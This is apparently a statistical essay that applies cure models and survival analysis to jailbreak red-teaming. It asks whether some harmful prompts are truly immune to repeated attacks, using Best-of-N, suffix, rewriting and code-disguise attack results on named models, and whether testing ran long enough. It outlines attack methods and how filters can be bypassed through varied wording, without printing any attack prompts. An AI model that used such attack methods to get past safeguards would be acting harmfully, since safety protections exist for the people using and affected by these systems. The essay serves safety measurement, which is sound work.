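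Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with the exponential and Weibull distributions, which also have no maximum value. Maller and colleagues accept such distributions if the chance of an extremely long survival time is negligible, and mention 1 percent as a possible cutoff. Of the susceptible prompts among the 200, 1 percent would remain unbroken after 100 attempts under the geometric fit, but 12 percent would under the Weibull fit. An analyst therefore has to choose a latency distribution to judge whether the follow-up was long enough to make that choice unnecessary.

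A parametric latency can substitute for the missing follow-up, because a Weibull curve known exactly up to attempt 100 has only one possible continuation. In practice, Maller and colleagues explain, if the survival curve is still falling when the study ends, very different immune fractions, including zero, have almost the same likelihood, and the estimates are imprecise. Other statisticians have called this near non-identifiability. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite an analysis of six cancer trials that compared cure models' estimates of mean survival at an earlier and a later follow-up. The early estimates sometimes differed substantially from the later ones, in no predictable direction.

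Covariates can also make up for some missing follow-up, but only under another assumption. In *Accelerated failure time vs Cox proportional hazards mixture cure models*, Parsa and Van Keilegom (2023) prove that the accelerated failure time model, in which a covariate stretches the time scale, needs sufficient follow-up only for some values of the covariates. If longer prompts differed from shorter ones only in taking more effort, testers could run a range of shorter prompts to the end, estimate the stretching from them, and stop earlier on the longest. But if the longest prompts need a different kind of attack, the estimate would be wrong, and the short test on them might not reveal the error. In data from a breast cancer trial, Parsa and Van Keilegom found that this model and the proportional hazards model both fitted well where follow-up was sufficient, but differed drastically elsewhere.

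### No immune prompts, only very hard ones

The first row of the 200-prompt table, where no prompt is immune, is more than a mathematical possibility. It follows from a simple account of jailbreaking in which every prompt can break, but some have per-attempt success rates very close to zero. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* models the rates this way, with a beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

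p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

where a and b are positive constants. The average success rate is a/(a + b). If a is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so many prompts have tiny rates although none has a rate of exactly zero.

Averaging the survival probability (1 − p)^t over the beta distribution just adds t to the exponent of (1 − p), so the survival curve for the whole set is a ratio of two beta functions:

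S(t) = B(a, b + t) / B(a, b) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + t) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + t)]

Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The distribution of the first break is called beta-geometric. Its hazard on attempt t is

h(t) = a / (a + b + t − 1)

With a = 0.3 and b = 5, the hazard is 5.7 percent on the first attempt, 2.1 percent on the tenth and 0.29 percent on the hundredth. As before, it falls only because the easier prompts break first.

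For large t, the ratio of gamma functions simplifies to a power law:

S(t) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × t^(−a)

For these values, the fraction of prompts still unbroken after t attempts is about 1.59 × t^(−0.3), so each doubling of the attempts breaks about 19 percent of the remaining prompts. The curve approaches zero so slowly that its end looks like a plateau. Of 200 prompts, about 58 would break in the first ten attempts and only two or three in attempts 91 to 100.

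The beta-geometric curve with a = 0.3 and b = 5 gives 71, 48 and 39 percent of prompts unbroken after 10, 50 and 100 attempts, almost exactly the recorded shares. In this distribution, about 22 percent of prompts have a success rate below one in a thousand, and about 3 percent have one below one in a million. The fit remains good when an immune group is added to the beta distribution.

| Immune fraction | Beta distribution for the rest | Breaks in 1–10 | Breaks in 11–50 | Breaks in 51–100 | Unbroken |
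|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | | 58 | 46 | 17 | 79 |
| 0% | a = 0.3, b = 5 | 58.2 | 46.3 | 16.9 | 78.6 |
| 20% | a = 0.5, b = 7 | 58.4 | 46.4 | 15.0 | 80.2 |
| 30% | a = 0.85, b = 12 | 56.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 80.9 |

The differences from the recorded counts are well within what chance would produce. Statisticians call this type of model, with an immune group and varying susceptibility in the rest, a mixture cure frailty model. *Identifiability of a mixture cure frailty model* (Peng and Zhang, 2008) examines when such models are identifiable in theory. In this example, immune fractions from zero to at least 30 percent fit the records even after we choose a single family for the latency.

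The beta-geometric model, which assumes no immune prompts, fits about as well as the Weibull and log-normal cure models, with two parameters instead of three. Its AIC is therefore better by about 2 points, which is not strong evidence. Knowing the exact attempt on which each prompt broke would help more. The beta-geometric model predicts about 11 breaks on the first attempt, while the Weibull cure model predicts 18. A record of 11 would be evidence against that Weibull distribution, but not against immune prompts in general.

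If every prompt has a fixed success rate, the upper limit on the immune fraction π falls from 39.5 to about 37 percent for the recorded shares. Susceptible prompts with low rates would sometimes remain unbroken at the end of the test, so the unbroken prompts can't all be immune. At the new upper limit, 18 percent of the prompts break immediately and 45 percent have a success rate of 2.7 percent per attempt. The lower limit remains zero.

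### Attempts after the first break

Testers normally stop attacking a prompt once it breaks, so they learn little about how easy it was to break. Two prompts may both break on the second attempt, even if one would break 60 times in 100 attempts and the other only three times. Testers can estimate the spread of success rates much better by making N attempts on every prompt and counting the breaks.

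The accuracy of the estimates depends on the number of attempts per prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* simulated 159 prompts with jailbreak rates drawn from a beta distribution with a = 0.4 and b = 4, then estimated a and b from the number of successful attempts on each prompt. Ten attempts per prompt gave clearly better estimates than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000. But the simulation contained no immune prompts, and the fitted model allowed for none. It shows that 50 attempts per prompt are enough to fit a beta distribution, but not whether they are enough to tell a very small rate from zero.

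With two attempts per prompt, a set that contains immune prompts can give the same results as one that doesn't. Suppose half of the prompts are immune and the other half have a success rate of 20 percent. Then 82 percent of all prompts never break, 16 percent break once and 2 percent break twice. Now suppose that no prompt is immune, 80 percent have a success rate of 5 percent, and 20 percent have one of 30 percent. The shares are again 82, 16 and 2 percent. More attempts per prompt would distinguish these two sets, but for any fixed number of attempts N, another such pair gives identical results, with the lowest success rates in the set without immune prompts closer to zero.

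For a prompt with success rate p, the probability of k breaks in N attempts is a polynomial in p of degree N, so the counts depend on the distribution of success rates only through its first N moments, the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^N. The average survival probabilities (1 − p)^t, for t up to N, determine the same moments. With unlimited prompts and fixed success rates, recording only each prompt's first break would therefore be as informative as counting all its breaks in N attempts. With a few hundred prompts, continuing past the first break gives much more precise estimates.

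Statisticians have studied the same problem with coins that each have an unknown chance of heads, aiming to recover the distribution of those chances. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) estimates the distribution's first t moments from t tosses of each coin and recovers the distribution with an error of order 1/t. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves the same rate for maximum likelihood when t grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of coins. Both measure the error by earth mover's distance, the average amount by which the chances would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. This distance barely changes when chances of zero are replaced by chances near zero. If 20 percent of prompts have a success rate of one in a thousand instead of zero, the distance is only 0.0002. With 100 attempts per prompt, an error of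 1/t would be 0.01, which is 50 times larger.

More attempts on the unbroken prompts help only a little in determining whether any are immune. If all 79 had a success rate of one in 10,000 per attempt, another 100 attempts on each would still produce no breaks about 45 percent of the time.

Results from repeated attempts can still be evidence against the beta distribution. With a = 0.3 and b = 5, about 23 of the 200 prompts should break exactly once in 100 attempts, and about 47 should break one to three times. If almost every prompt in a test broke either never or more than ten times, a smooth spread of rates would be hard to defend. The prompts would seem to form two groups, although the rate in the lower group could be either zero or one in a million.

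### When a cure model is still reasonable

The case for cure models relies on knowledge from outside the survival curve. Some of it concerns the latency, which is the distribution of the number of attempts needed to break a prompt that isn't immune. If each attempt is an independent draw from the same attack family, every prompt has a fixed success rate, and the hazard for the whole set can't rise. That rules out a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter above 1, for example, but not the beta-geometric distribution, so it isn't enough to show that any prompt is immune.

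Knowledge of the safeguards can provide evidence of immunity that no survival curve could. Suppose the logs show that one filter blocked every attempt on 60 of the 79 surviving prompts before the model could answer. The developer could then test the filter separately on 100,000 more rewordings of those prompts, using far less compute. If it blocked them all, the result would support an immune fraction of about 30 percent. The filter might still fail once in a million attempts, however. To show that it never fails, the developer would have to show from its rules that it blocks every wording in the attack family.

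Another defense is that a very low success rate may be close enough to zero for the decision at hand. Silva-Resende and colleagues describe two such tolerances that cancer researchers have used to define a time to cure. One is the time when fewer than 10 percent of the patients expected to die of the cancer are still alive. The other is the time when a surviving patient has a 95 percent probability of being cured. Neither avoids the identifiability problem, because both depend on a fitted model. For the 200 prompts, the only fit that gives the surviving prompts at least a 95 percent probability of being immune is the geometric one, which the chi-square test had already rejected.

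A tolerance stated in terms of the attacker's budget is more useful for jailbreaks. A prompt could count as practically immune if an attacker who makes M attempts has at most a probability ε of breaking it:

1 − (1 − p)^M ≤ ε, or roughly p ≤ ε/M when ε is small

With a budget of M = 10,000 attempts and ε = 0.05, a prompt qualifies if its success rate per attempt is below about one in 195,000. Under the beta distribution with a = 0.3 and b = 5, about 5 percent of prompts would qualify, although none is strictly immune. The difference between a success rate of zero and one in a billion no longer matters, and other people can dispute or update the budget.

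Testers therefore have to estimate S(M), the share of prompts that survive M attempts. They can measure it directly by making M attempts on each prompt, without deciding whether the survivors are immune. If they stop earlier, they still need a model to predict the rest of the curve, and models that agree up to attempt 100 may disagree by attempt 10,000.

M also has to cover the attempts of everyone who might attack. A prompt with a success rate of one in 195,000 would probably withstand one person making 10,000 attempts, but if 1,000 people each made 10,000 independent attempts, they would break it about 51 times on average.

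## What attacks with thousands of attempts show

A few researchers have continued attacks to 10,000 attempts per prompt, which shows what survival curves look like after the first 100. Most used best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker scrambles some letters in a harmful request, changes capitals at random, swaps in a few wrong characters and sends the result to the model. If the answer is harmless, the attacker tries again with new random changes, up to N times. The changes don't depend on earlier answers, so each prompt has a fixed success rate per attempt, and the shape of the survival curve depends only on how these rates vary between prompts.

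On a log-log plot, the survival curve S(N) could end in three ways. If it follows a power law, S(N) ≈ aN^(−b), it keeps falling in a straight line. If every prompt's success rate is at or above some positive minimum, the curve bends downward as its decay becomes exponential. If some prompts are immune, the curve levels off at π.

### The power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests. They broke 89 percent of the requests on GPT-4o, 78 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about half on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 41 percent had broken after 100 attempts. They described the success rate (ASR) with the formula

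−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

When most requests have been broken, −log(ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate, is close to the share still unbroken, so a power law for −log(ASR) is approximately a power law for that share. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text models. The forecasts were consistently too low where the final success rate was high.

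Hughes and colleagues suggested that the attack might eventually break any request, but the formula leads to that conclusion for all positive a and b, because aN^(−b) goes to zero as N grows. It would predict the same even for a set that contained immune prompts.

Two of their curves, for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, did flatten at large N, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to grading. An automatic judge stopped the attack on a request when it detected a break, and people checked the answer later. If they rejected it, the request counted as unbroken, although nobody had resumed the attack. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a judge that stops the run also affects which answers a second judge can assess. Counting requests with rejected answers as survivors of all 10,000 attempts, instead of censoring them where the run stopped, creates a plateau that is not evidence of immunity.

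A false plateau can also appear if the attempts are too similar. Zhang and colleagues found this error in their own experiments. They had sent the same wording of each request to a model at temperature 0, so the 100 attempts on each request were nearly identical. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1, unless a filter or the model keeps returning the same refusal.

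### From 100 attempts to 1,000

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* tests whether a beta distribution of success rates, the assumption behind the beta-geometric curve, can predict the results of larger budgets. Its method, SABER, measures survival after n attempts, estimates the beta parameter a from the number of breaks on each prompt, and extends the curve as a power law:

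S(N) = S(n) × (n/N)^a

The experiments used 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests for every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The attacks were random text noise, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, and a model trained to rewrite requests. The table gives the results for one judge, GPT-4.1-mini with a grading prompt.

| Attack | Target | Unbroken after 100 | Unbroken after 1,000 | SABER forecast for 1,000 |
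|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 28% | 30% |
| Suffixes | Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Text noise | GPT-4.1-mini | 33% | 11% | 17% |
| Text noise | Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 12% | 11% |
| Rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Rewriting | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 7% | 9% |

Across all 12 combinations, the average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed share of successes as its true rate, had an average error of 12.0 points. That method treats every request still unbroken after 100 attempts as immune, with a success rate of zero. But on average, 20 percent of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts, and about three-fifths of those broke by attempt 1,000.

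If many requests were immune, a model without an immune group, such as SABER, should predict too many breaks. SABER instead predicted too few in nine combinations and too many in only two.

The beta distribution passed goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 combinations. The paper links the three failed tests partly to an excess of prompts with success rates near 0 or 1. An excess near 0 could suggest an immune group, but very few requests could have been immune in the two clearest failures, where 98.7 and 99.3 percent broke within 1,000 attempts.

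Immunity is hardest to rule out for the suffix attack on GPT-4.1-mini. With the fitted value of a = 0.15, ten times as many attempts would break only 29 percent of the remaining requests. Halving the 28 percent still unbroken after 1,000 attempts would take about 100,000 attempts. An attacker who made fewer would see little difference between this curve and one where a quarter of the requests were immune.

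### Does the curve end in an exponential?

According to Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the shape of the curve depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. They drew repeated answers from Llama and OLMo models and used a Mistral model as the judge. With plain requests, survival followed a power law. When they added adversarial text written by GCG or another automated method, AutoDAN, survival could fall faster:

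S(k) ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here k is the number of answers drawn. Each prompt has some probability of producing a safe answer, and after many draws the survivors are mostly the prompts where this probability is highest. If its upper limit is e^(−μ), even the safest prompt has at least a 1 − e^(−μ) chance of producing an unsafe answer on each draw. The exponent ν describes how rare prompts near this limit are. The formula also covers the case of an immune group, where ν and μ are both zero and S(k) settles at C.

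The exponential term appeared for only some models. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B departed strongly from a power law, but the curve for a much stronger model, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, nearly followed one.

Biroli argues that the single hardest prompt in a limited set can make the curve end in an exponential decline. Once nearly all the other prompts have broken, the curve for P prompts after N attempts becomes (1 − p_min)^N / P, where p_min is the hardest prompt's success rate. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this began after about 100 attempts, according to the main judge's verdicts. The slope on the logarithmic graph then steepened from about 2 to about 100.

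Adding prompts can distinguish the two explanations. If the bend moves to larger N, as it did in Biroli's data, the limited number of prompts caused it. If there were a real minimum success rate, the bend would stay in roughly the same place. Biroli's result doesn't refute that of Halder and colleagues, because the model behind Biroli's result doesn't cover attacks like GCG, and a strong attack may well raise the success rate of every prompt. Under either explanation, the set can't contain an immune prompt if its curve really ends in an exponential, because one immune prompt among 400 would keep survival at or above 0.25 percent.

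### Biroli's test with 10,000 attempts

Biroli's model describes one prompt under one random perturbation. The chance that a single answer is a break is

p = exp(−α − η/T)

with a maximum of 1. The prompt has a fixed barrier α, the perturbation adds a random barrier η, and T is the sampling temperature. Across prompts, α has a normal distribution. For each prompt, η has an exponential distribution with a rate β that varies between prompts, and log β is also normal. The model has five parameters, which are the means and spreads of α and log β and the correlation between them.

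Averaging over perturbations gives each prompt an effective barrier, E = −log(success rate). This barrier is roughly normally distributed across prompts, so the success rates are roughly log-normal. Extremely low success rates are rarer than under a beta distribution, so the survival curve keeps getting steeper instead of settling into a power law.

The experiments used five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct models each received 400 prompts from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B received 100 each. Most runs added random noise to the model's internal numerical representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. Biroli tuned the noise so that 1 to 5 percent of attempts on a typical prompt succeeded.

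For the two Qwen-Instruct models, Biroli made 100 noisy versions of each prompt and drew 300 answers to each version. Fits to these data predicted the results of a separate run with 10,000 noisy versions per prompt and one answer to each. The last three columns of the table give the typical factor by which each prediction missed the measured survival between attempts 100 and 10,000. Granite and HarmBench are the two automated judges.

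| Model | Judge | Never broken in 10,000 attempts | Biroli's model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | Granite | 0 of 400 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 20 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 5 of 400 | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3B | Both agree | 39 of 400 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 7B | Granite | 4 of 400 | 1.23 | 1.94 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 7B | HarmBench | 25 of 400 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.6 |
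| Qwen 7B | Both agree | 43 of 400 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.4 |

Biroli's model had the smallest error in every row. When it was fitted to a random half of the prompts, its typical error on the other half was a factor of 1.05 to 1.16 under the two stricter labels, compared with 1.27 to 1.61 for the beta distribution.

The curves showed no sign of leveling off in the range where they were easiest to read. On the 7-billion-parameter model with HarmBench labels, the slope implied that doubling the number of attempts would break about 9 percent of the remaining prompts at attempt 30 and about 36 percent at attempt 3,000. If most of the remaining prompts had been immune, this figure would have been falling toward zero.

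The forecasts are less impressive than a hundredfold extrapolation suggests. The fits used 100 noisy versions of each prompt and 300 answers to each version, or 30,000 answers per prompt. That is three times as many as in the run they predicted, so a tester with only 100 answers per prompt should not expect the same accuracy.

### The prompts that never broke

Biroli's forecasts keep never-broken prompts as censored observations. Dropping the hardest prompts instead lowers Llama's average barrier from 2.75 to 2.05, shrinks the estimated spread of the barriers from 1.89 to 1.36, and makes forecasts worse. When labels required both judges to agree, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.05 to a factor of 1.47 for the smaller Qwen model and 1.67 for the larger.

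Some prompts that survived 10,000 attempts could be broken by the same kind of noise. On the smaller Qwen model, 39 prompts were unbroken after 10,000 attempts when both judges had to agree, but only 23 were unbroken in the data with 30,000 answers per prompt. If the judges were right, at least 16 of the 39 broke in that data. On the larger model, the counts were 43 and 36, so at least seven of the 43 broke.

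The number of prompts that never break also depends on the noise level. In a smaller test on the 3-billion-parameter model, 14 of 100 prompts never broke at half the usual noise level, and three never broke at about five-eighths of it. At higher levels, all 100 broke. An immune fraction estimated at one noise level would not apply at another.

Far more requests survived in a second set of prompts. Biroli made 1,950 attempts on each of 200 HarmBench requests with the smaller Qwen model. By the HarmBench judge, 86 requests never broke, and the number rose to 135 when both judges had to agree that a request had broken. The share of surviving requests barely changed over the test, so all the competing models predicted it to within about 10 percent. These results are compatible with an immune fraction anywhere from zero to about two-thirds.

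### The human audit

Biroli hand-labeled 500 answers from the smaller model's 10,000-attempt run without seeing the judges' verdicts, and set aside 37 as unclear. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content. After weighting for how common each type of verdict was, 14 percent of the breaks Granite reported were real, compared with 79 percent of those HarmBench reported and 88 percent of those both reported.

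Granite's errors were worst on the 20 hardest prompts, which matter most for the end of the curve. Only two of the 97 clearly labeled answers that Granite alone had flagged on these prompts were harmful. Its false-positive rate on them was about 1.4 percent, enough to produce about 140 false breaks per prompt in 10,000 attempts. The zero in the first row of the table is therefore not evidence that every prompt was breakable.

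The audit also weakens Biroli's clearest example of an exponential ending. The hardest prompt had a measured success rate of about one in 111, but most of its "successes" were probably judge errors. The explanation based on a limited set still works mathematically, but in this example the curve ended at the judge's error rate. The same could happen in other studies, because a judge that wrongly reported a break on a fixed share of answers would make μ positive in Halder and colleagues' formula, even if some prompts were immune.

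The judges also missed some breaks, and the audit gives only a rough estimate of how many. Of 96 labeled answers that both judges had passed as safe, three were harmful, a miss rate of 3 percent with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 9 percent. Both judges passed 3.8 million answers in the full run, so that rate would mean about 119,000 missed breaks, four times as many as the judges caught between them. If the missed breaks were spread evenly, each prompt would have about 300, and none of the 39 survivors would be unbroken. They could also be concentrated on prompts that the judges already counted as broken. Reading a sample of answers from the 39 prompts would help settle this.

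### Has anyone fitted an immune group?

The large-budget studies compare one smooth curve with another. I found none that tests a continuous spread of success rates against the same spread with an immune group added. SABER's appendix gives a formula for such a mixture and mentions safety filters, hard refusals and restricted sampling as possible causes of immunity, but its experiments don't fit this formula to data.

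Zhang and colleagues fitted a mixture of an immune group and a beta distribution to attacks on three open models. The models were protected by SAGE, a defense that tells the model to assess a request before answering. The attack disguised each of 100 requests as a piece of code to complete and drew 100 answers to each. It broke 67 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 22 on Qwen2.5-7B and 15 on Gemma-2-9B. The fitted mixture's estimates for the same 100 attempts were about 55, 19 and 9. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were about 64, 22 and 14, slightly below the numbers that 100 attempts had already broken.

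Zhang and colleagues blame the beta distribution, because some requests broke almost every time while many others broke rarely. Their fitting method may also have contributed, because it matched the moments of the success rates, which depend mostly on the requests that broke easily. A maximum likelihood fit would be a fairer test. The counts were also unstable where breaks were rare. When they repeated the Gemma experiment with a different random seed and different hardware, 8 requests broke instead of 15.

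*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes attack success as a saturating exponential function of the attacker's computation, which rises and then levels off. If the curve levels off below 100 percent, it has the same form as a mixture cure model with exponential latency. But a good fit wouldn't show that the remaining requests are immune.

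A request is most plausibly immune to jailbreaking when a filter protects the model, but the longest attacks mostly avoided filters. Hughes and colleagues turned off Gemini's optional filter, and Biroli attacked open models directly. Zhang and colleagues put LlamaGuard-3, an open filter model, in front of Llama-3.1-8B. When they sent each request 100 times, disguised in the same code each time, the filter blocked every attempt on 86 of 100 requests and let every attempt through on ten. When they instead scrambled the plain requests differently each time, at least one version got through the filter for 53 requests. Only 16 of these produced a jailbreak, because the model refused most of the rest. The two attacks differ in more than how much the wording varied, but the results suggest that a filter can practically always block one wording of a request and still let other wordings through.

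For unfiltered models, the evidence favors predicting survival up to 10,000 attempts with a continuous spread of success rates, but it doesn't rule out a small immune group. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, when both judges must agree, Biroli's fitted barriers have a mean of 6.74 and a standard deviation of 2.25. The table compares the resulting survival curve with one where 5 percent of prompts are immune and the barriers of the rest have a mean of 6.55 and a standard deviation of 1.95.

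| Attempts | Unbroken if none are immune | Unbroken if 5 percent are immune |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 6% |

With 400 prompts, the differences between the two models up to 10,000 attempts are too small to detect. At that point, 43 prompts (11 percent) were recorded as unbroken. If testers made 100,000 attempts on each of those 43, about six should remain unbroken under the first model and about 20 under the second. The test would take about 4.3 million answers, slightly more than the original run's 4 million, and people would have to check the reported breaks.

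Even a clear result would apply only to this kind of noise on a small open model. The strongest models tested in these large-budget studies were closed systems from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have a different spread of success rates.

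## How long testing has to run

The height of the plateau is a good estimate of the immune fraction π only if testing has lasted long enough for the susceptible prompts to break. Maller and Zhou made this condition precise in the early 1990s. Let τ₀ be the most effort any susceptible prompt could need, and τ the longest follow-up in the test. Follow-up is sufficient if τ₀ ≤ τ, and the final height of the Kaplan-Meier curve then approaches π as the number of prompts grows. Otherwise, it approaches a value above π.

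A finite list of templates with deterministic output can meet this condition, but random attempts never do, because a susceptible prompt always has some chance of surviving another attempt. So for most jailbreak tests, a tester can only assess whether the follow-up is long enough within some tolerance.

### Setting a tolerance

In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, Yuen and Musta (2024) call follow-up "practically" sufficient if less than a small share ε of susceptible units would still be unbroken when testing stops. They suggest ε = 1 percent. The plateau then overstates π by less than ε(1 − π), which is usually much smaller than the sampling error.

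For a Weibull latency, Silva-Resende and colleagues turn the tolerance into a required number of attempts:

t = λ × [−ln ε]^(1/k)

Setting ε = 0.01 in the Weibull fit to the 200 prompts (k = 0.589 and λ = 27.7) gives about 370 attempts. The same calculation with the other statistical models of those prompts gives very different answers.

| Model fitted to the first 100 attempts | Immune fraction | Attempts needed to break 99% of susceptible prompts |
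|---|---|---|
| Geometric cure model | 39% | 100 |
| Weibull cure model | 31% | 370 |
| Log-normal cure model | 22% | 2,800 |
| Beta-geometric, no immune prompts | 0% | 22 million |

The tester's 100 attempts would be enough only under the geometric model, which fits the records badly. The other three models fit well, but their estimates of the number of attempts needed differ by a factor of about 60,000. A tester can use the formula to plan the next stage of a test, but the result depends on the same latency assumption as π does.

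### The Maller-Zhou test

Maller and Zhou also proposed a test that needs no latency distribution. If susceptible units are still breaking when a large test ends, the last break should come close to the end. A long quiet stretch straight after a busy one suggests that the supply of susceptible units has run out. The null hypothesis is that follow-up is insufficient, so the tester needs positive evidence to reject it. In jailbreak terms, the steps are:

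1. Find t_max, the most attempts on any prompt, and t_last, the attempt number of the last break.
2. Measure the quiet stretch, t_max − t_last.
3. Measure the same distance back from t_last, to 2t_last − t_max.
4. Count the breaks in that earlier window, leaving out the last break itself. A high count is evidence that follow-up is sufficient.

Suppose the last break among the 200 prompts came at attempt 94. The quiet stretch is six attempts long, so the window covers attempts 88 to 93. If one prompt broke in that window, the count is 1.

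Mudunkotuwa and colleagues give an example with a high count, using data from 261 leukemia patients. The last event (a death, a relapse or a failure of the first treatment) came on day 1,679 and the longest follow-up was 2,659 days, so the final 980 days had no events. The 980 days before that, from day 699 to day 1,679, had 19 events, which was enough to conclude that follow-up was sufficient.

The original version of the test calculated a p-value as (1 − N/n)^n, where N is the count and n the number of units. With 200 units, a count of three gives 0.049 and passes at the 5 percent level, which is far too lenient. *Finite sample and asymptotic distributions of a statistic for sufficient follow-up* (Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar, 2023) derives the distribution of the count and finds that, in large samples with insufficient follow-up, it does not depend on any unknown parameter. If units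 leave the test at times spread evenly up to the end, the chance of a count of k or more is (3/4)^k. A count of at least three, enough to pass the original test with 200 units, would then occur 42 percent of the time.

The later survey by Maller and colleagues gives the 5 percent critical value as 9.41, so in practice the tester needs a count of ten. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual error rate at ten is 5.6 percent, so a strict 5 percent test would need eleven.

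### Equal budgets and discrete attempts

Red-teamers often give every prompt the same budget, so all the unbroken prompts leave the test at the same attempt. The theorem behind the critical value of 9.41 excludes this case, but a direct argument gives the distribution. If breaks arrive at a steady rate near the end of the test, the gap between the last two breaks is equally likely to be shorter or longer than the final quiet stretch. The chance of at least one break in the window is therefore 1/2, and the chance of at least k is (1/2)^k. The chance of five or more is 3.1 percent, so with equal budgets five breaks are enough evidence of sufficient follow-up. A count of at least 1 would occur half of the time with insufficient follow-up, so the count of 1 for the 200 prompts is no evidence of sufficiency.

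The argument treats attempts as continuous time, which is reasonable if fewer than one prompt breaks per attempt number near the end. With a very large set, some prompt will usually break on the final attempt. The quiet stretch then has zero length, and the test can't find that follow-up is sufficient, which is the right result when prompts are still breaking.

Sparse breaks are a bigger problem. In a long test, the quiet stretch can reach far back by chance, so the window covers a period when breaks were much more frequent. Suppose none of the 200 prompts is immune, they follow the beta-geometric model, and each receives up to 10,000 attempts. A tester using the five-break rule would wrongly find sufficient follow-up about 11 percent of the time, rather than 3 percent. Yuen and Musta found the same weakness in simulations with an exponential latency, where follow-up is never sufficient in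 the strict sense. The test with the 2023 critical values still indicated sufficient follow-up far more than 5 percent of the time.

### Testing for practically sufficient follow-up

Yuen and Musta's own test uses the rate of breaks at the end of follow-up. It assumes that this rate never rises in the tail, and it needs a horizon H, an attempt number after which breaks practically never happen. If more than a share ε of susceptible prompts remain at attempt τ, nearly all of them must break between τ and H, at a rate no higher than the rate at τ. The share of all prompts breaking per attempt at τ must therefore be at least about

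ε(1 − π) / (H − τ)

The analyst estimates the actual rate at τ from a smoothed Kaplan-Meier curve, constrained so that the rate never rises. If the estimate falls below the bound by more than a margin set by a bootstrap, the analyst concludes that follow-up is practically sufficient. Since π is unknown, the analyst uses the share of prompts broken so far in place of 1 − π.

For the 200 prompts, with ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, the bound is 0.01 × 0.605 / 900, or about one break in the whole set for every 740 attempts on each prompt. The tester recorded 17 breaks in the last 50 attempts, so follow-up is clearly too short.

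Red-teaming can easily meet two of the test's requirements. The first is the assumption about the tail, which holds if every prompt has a fixed success rate, because the expected number of first breaks then falls with each attempt. It could fail if the attacker learns during the red-teaming. Second, the theory requires some prompts to still be under attack at the end, which equal budgets ensure. In the simulations, error rates improved as the share of these prompts grew.

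The horizon is harder to justify because nobody knows an attempt number after which jailbreaks stop, whereas doctors can say that a cancer almost never returns after 30 years. Even in medicine, the choice of horizon can decide the result. Yuen and Musta applied the test to 1,233 breast cancer patients with up to 347 months of follow-up, using an ε of 2.5 percent. The p-value was 0.007 with a horizon of 30 years and 0.931 with a horizon of 40. They recommend a longer horizon when in doubt, since this makes the test more cautious.

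The tolerance also has to suit the size of the set. Among the 200 prompts, one percent of the susceptible ones is only one or two, and no test can reliably show whether one slow prompt remains.

### Follow-up by group

Harm categories may need different numbers of attempts. Suppose a set has equal numbers of susceptible fraud and weapons requests, and that fraud requests break on 2 percent of attempts and weapons requests on 1 percent. After 400 attempts on each request, 0.9 percent of all the susceptible requests remain unbroken, which meets the 1 percent tolerance. But 1.8 percent of the susceptible weapons requests remain unbroken, so the tester would overstate π for that category by more than the tolerance.

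*Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) extends the test to this situation in two ways. The "all groups" method tests each group separately and requires every one to pass. The "worst group" method uses bootstrap samples to pick the group where follow-up is least likely to be sufficient, and tests only that one. The table gives results from one of the paper's simulations, in which 1,000 units were divided about equally between two groups and 70 percent of the units were susceptible. The tolerance is 1 percent, so follow-up is sufficient only if more than 99 percent of the susceptible units in each group would have had the event by the end of follow-up.

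| Susceptible units with the event by the end (group A, group B) | Found sufficient, all groups | Found sufficient, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| 99.9%, 95% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 99.9%, 99% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| 99.5%, 99.5% | 5.4% | 15.8% |
| 99.9%, 99.9% | 83.2% | 89.0% |

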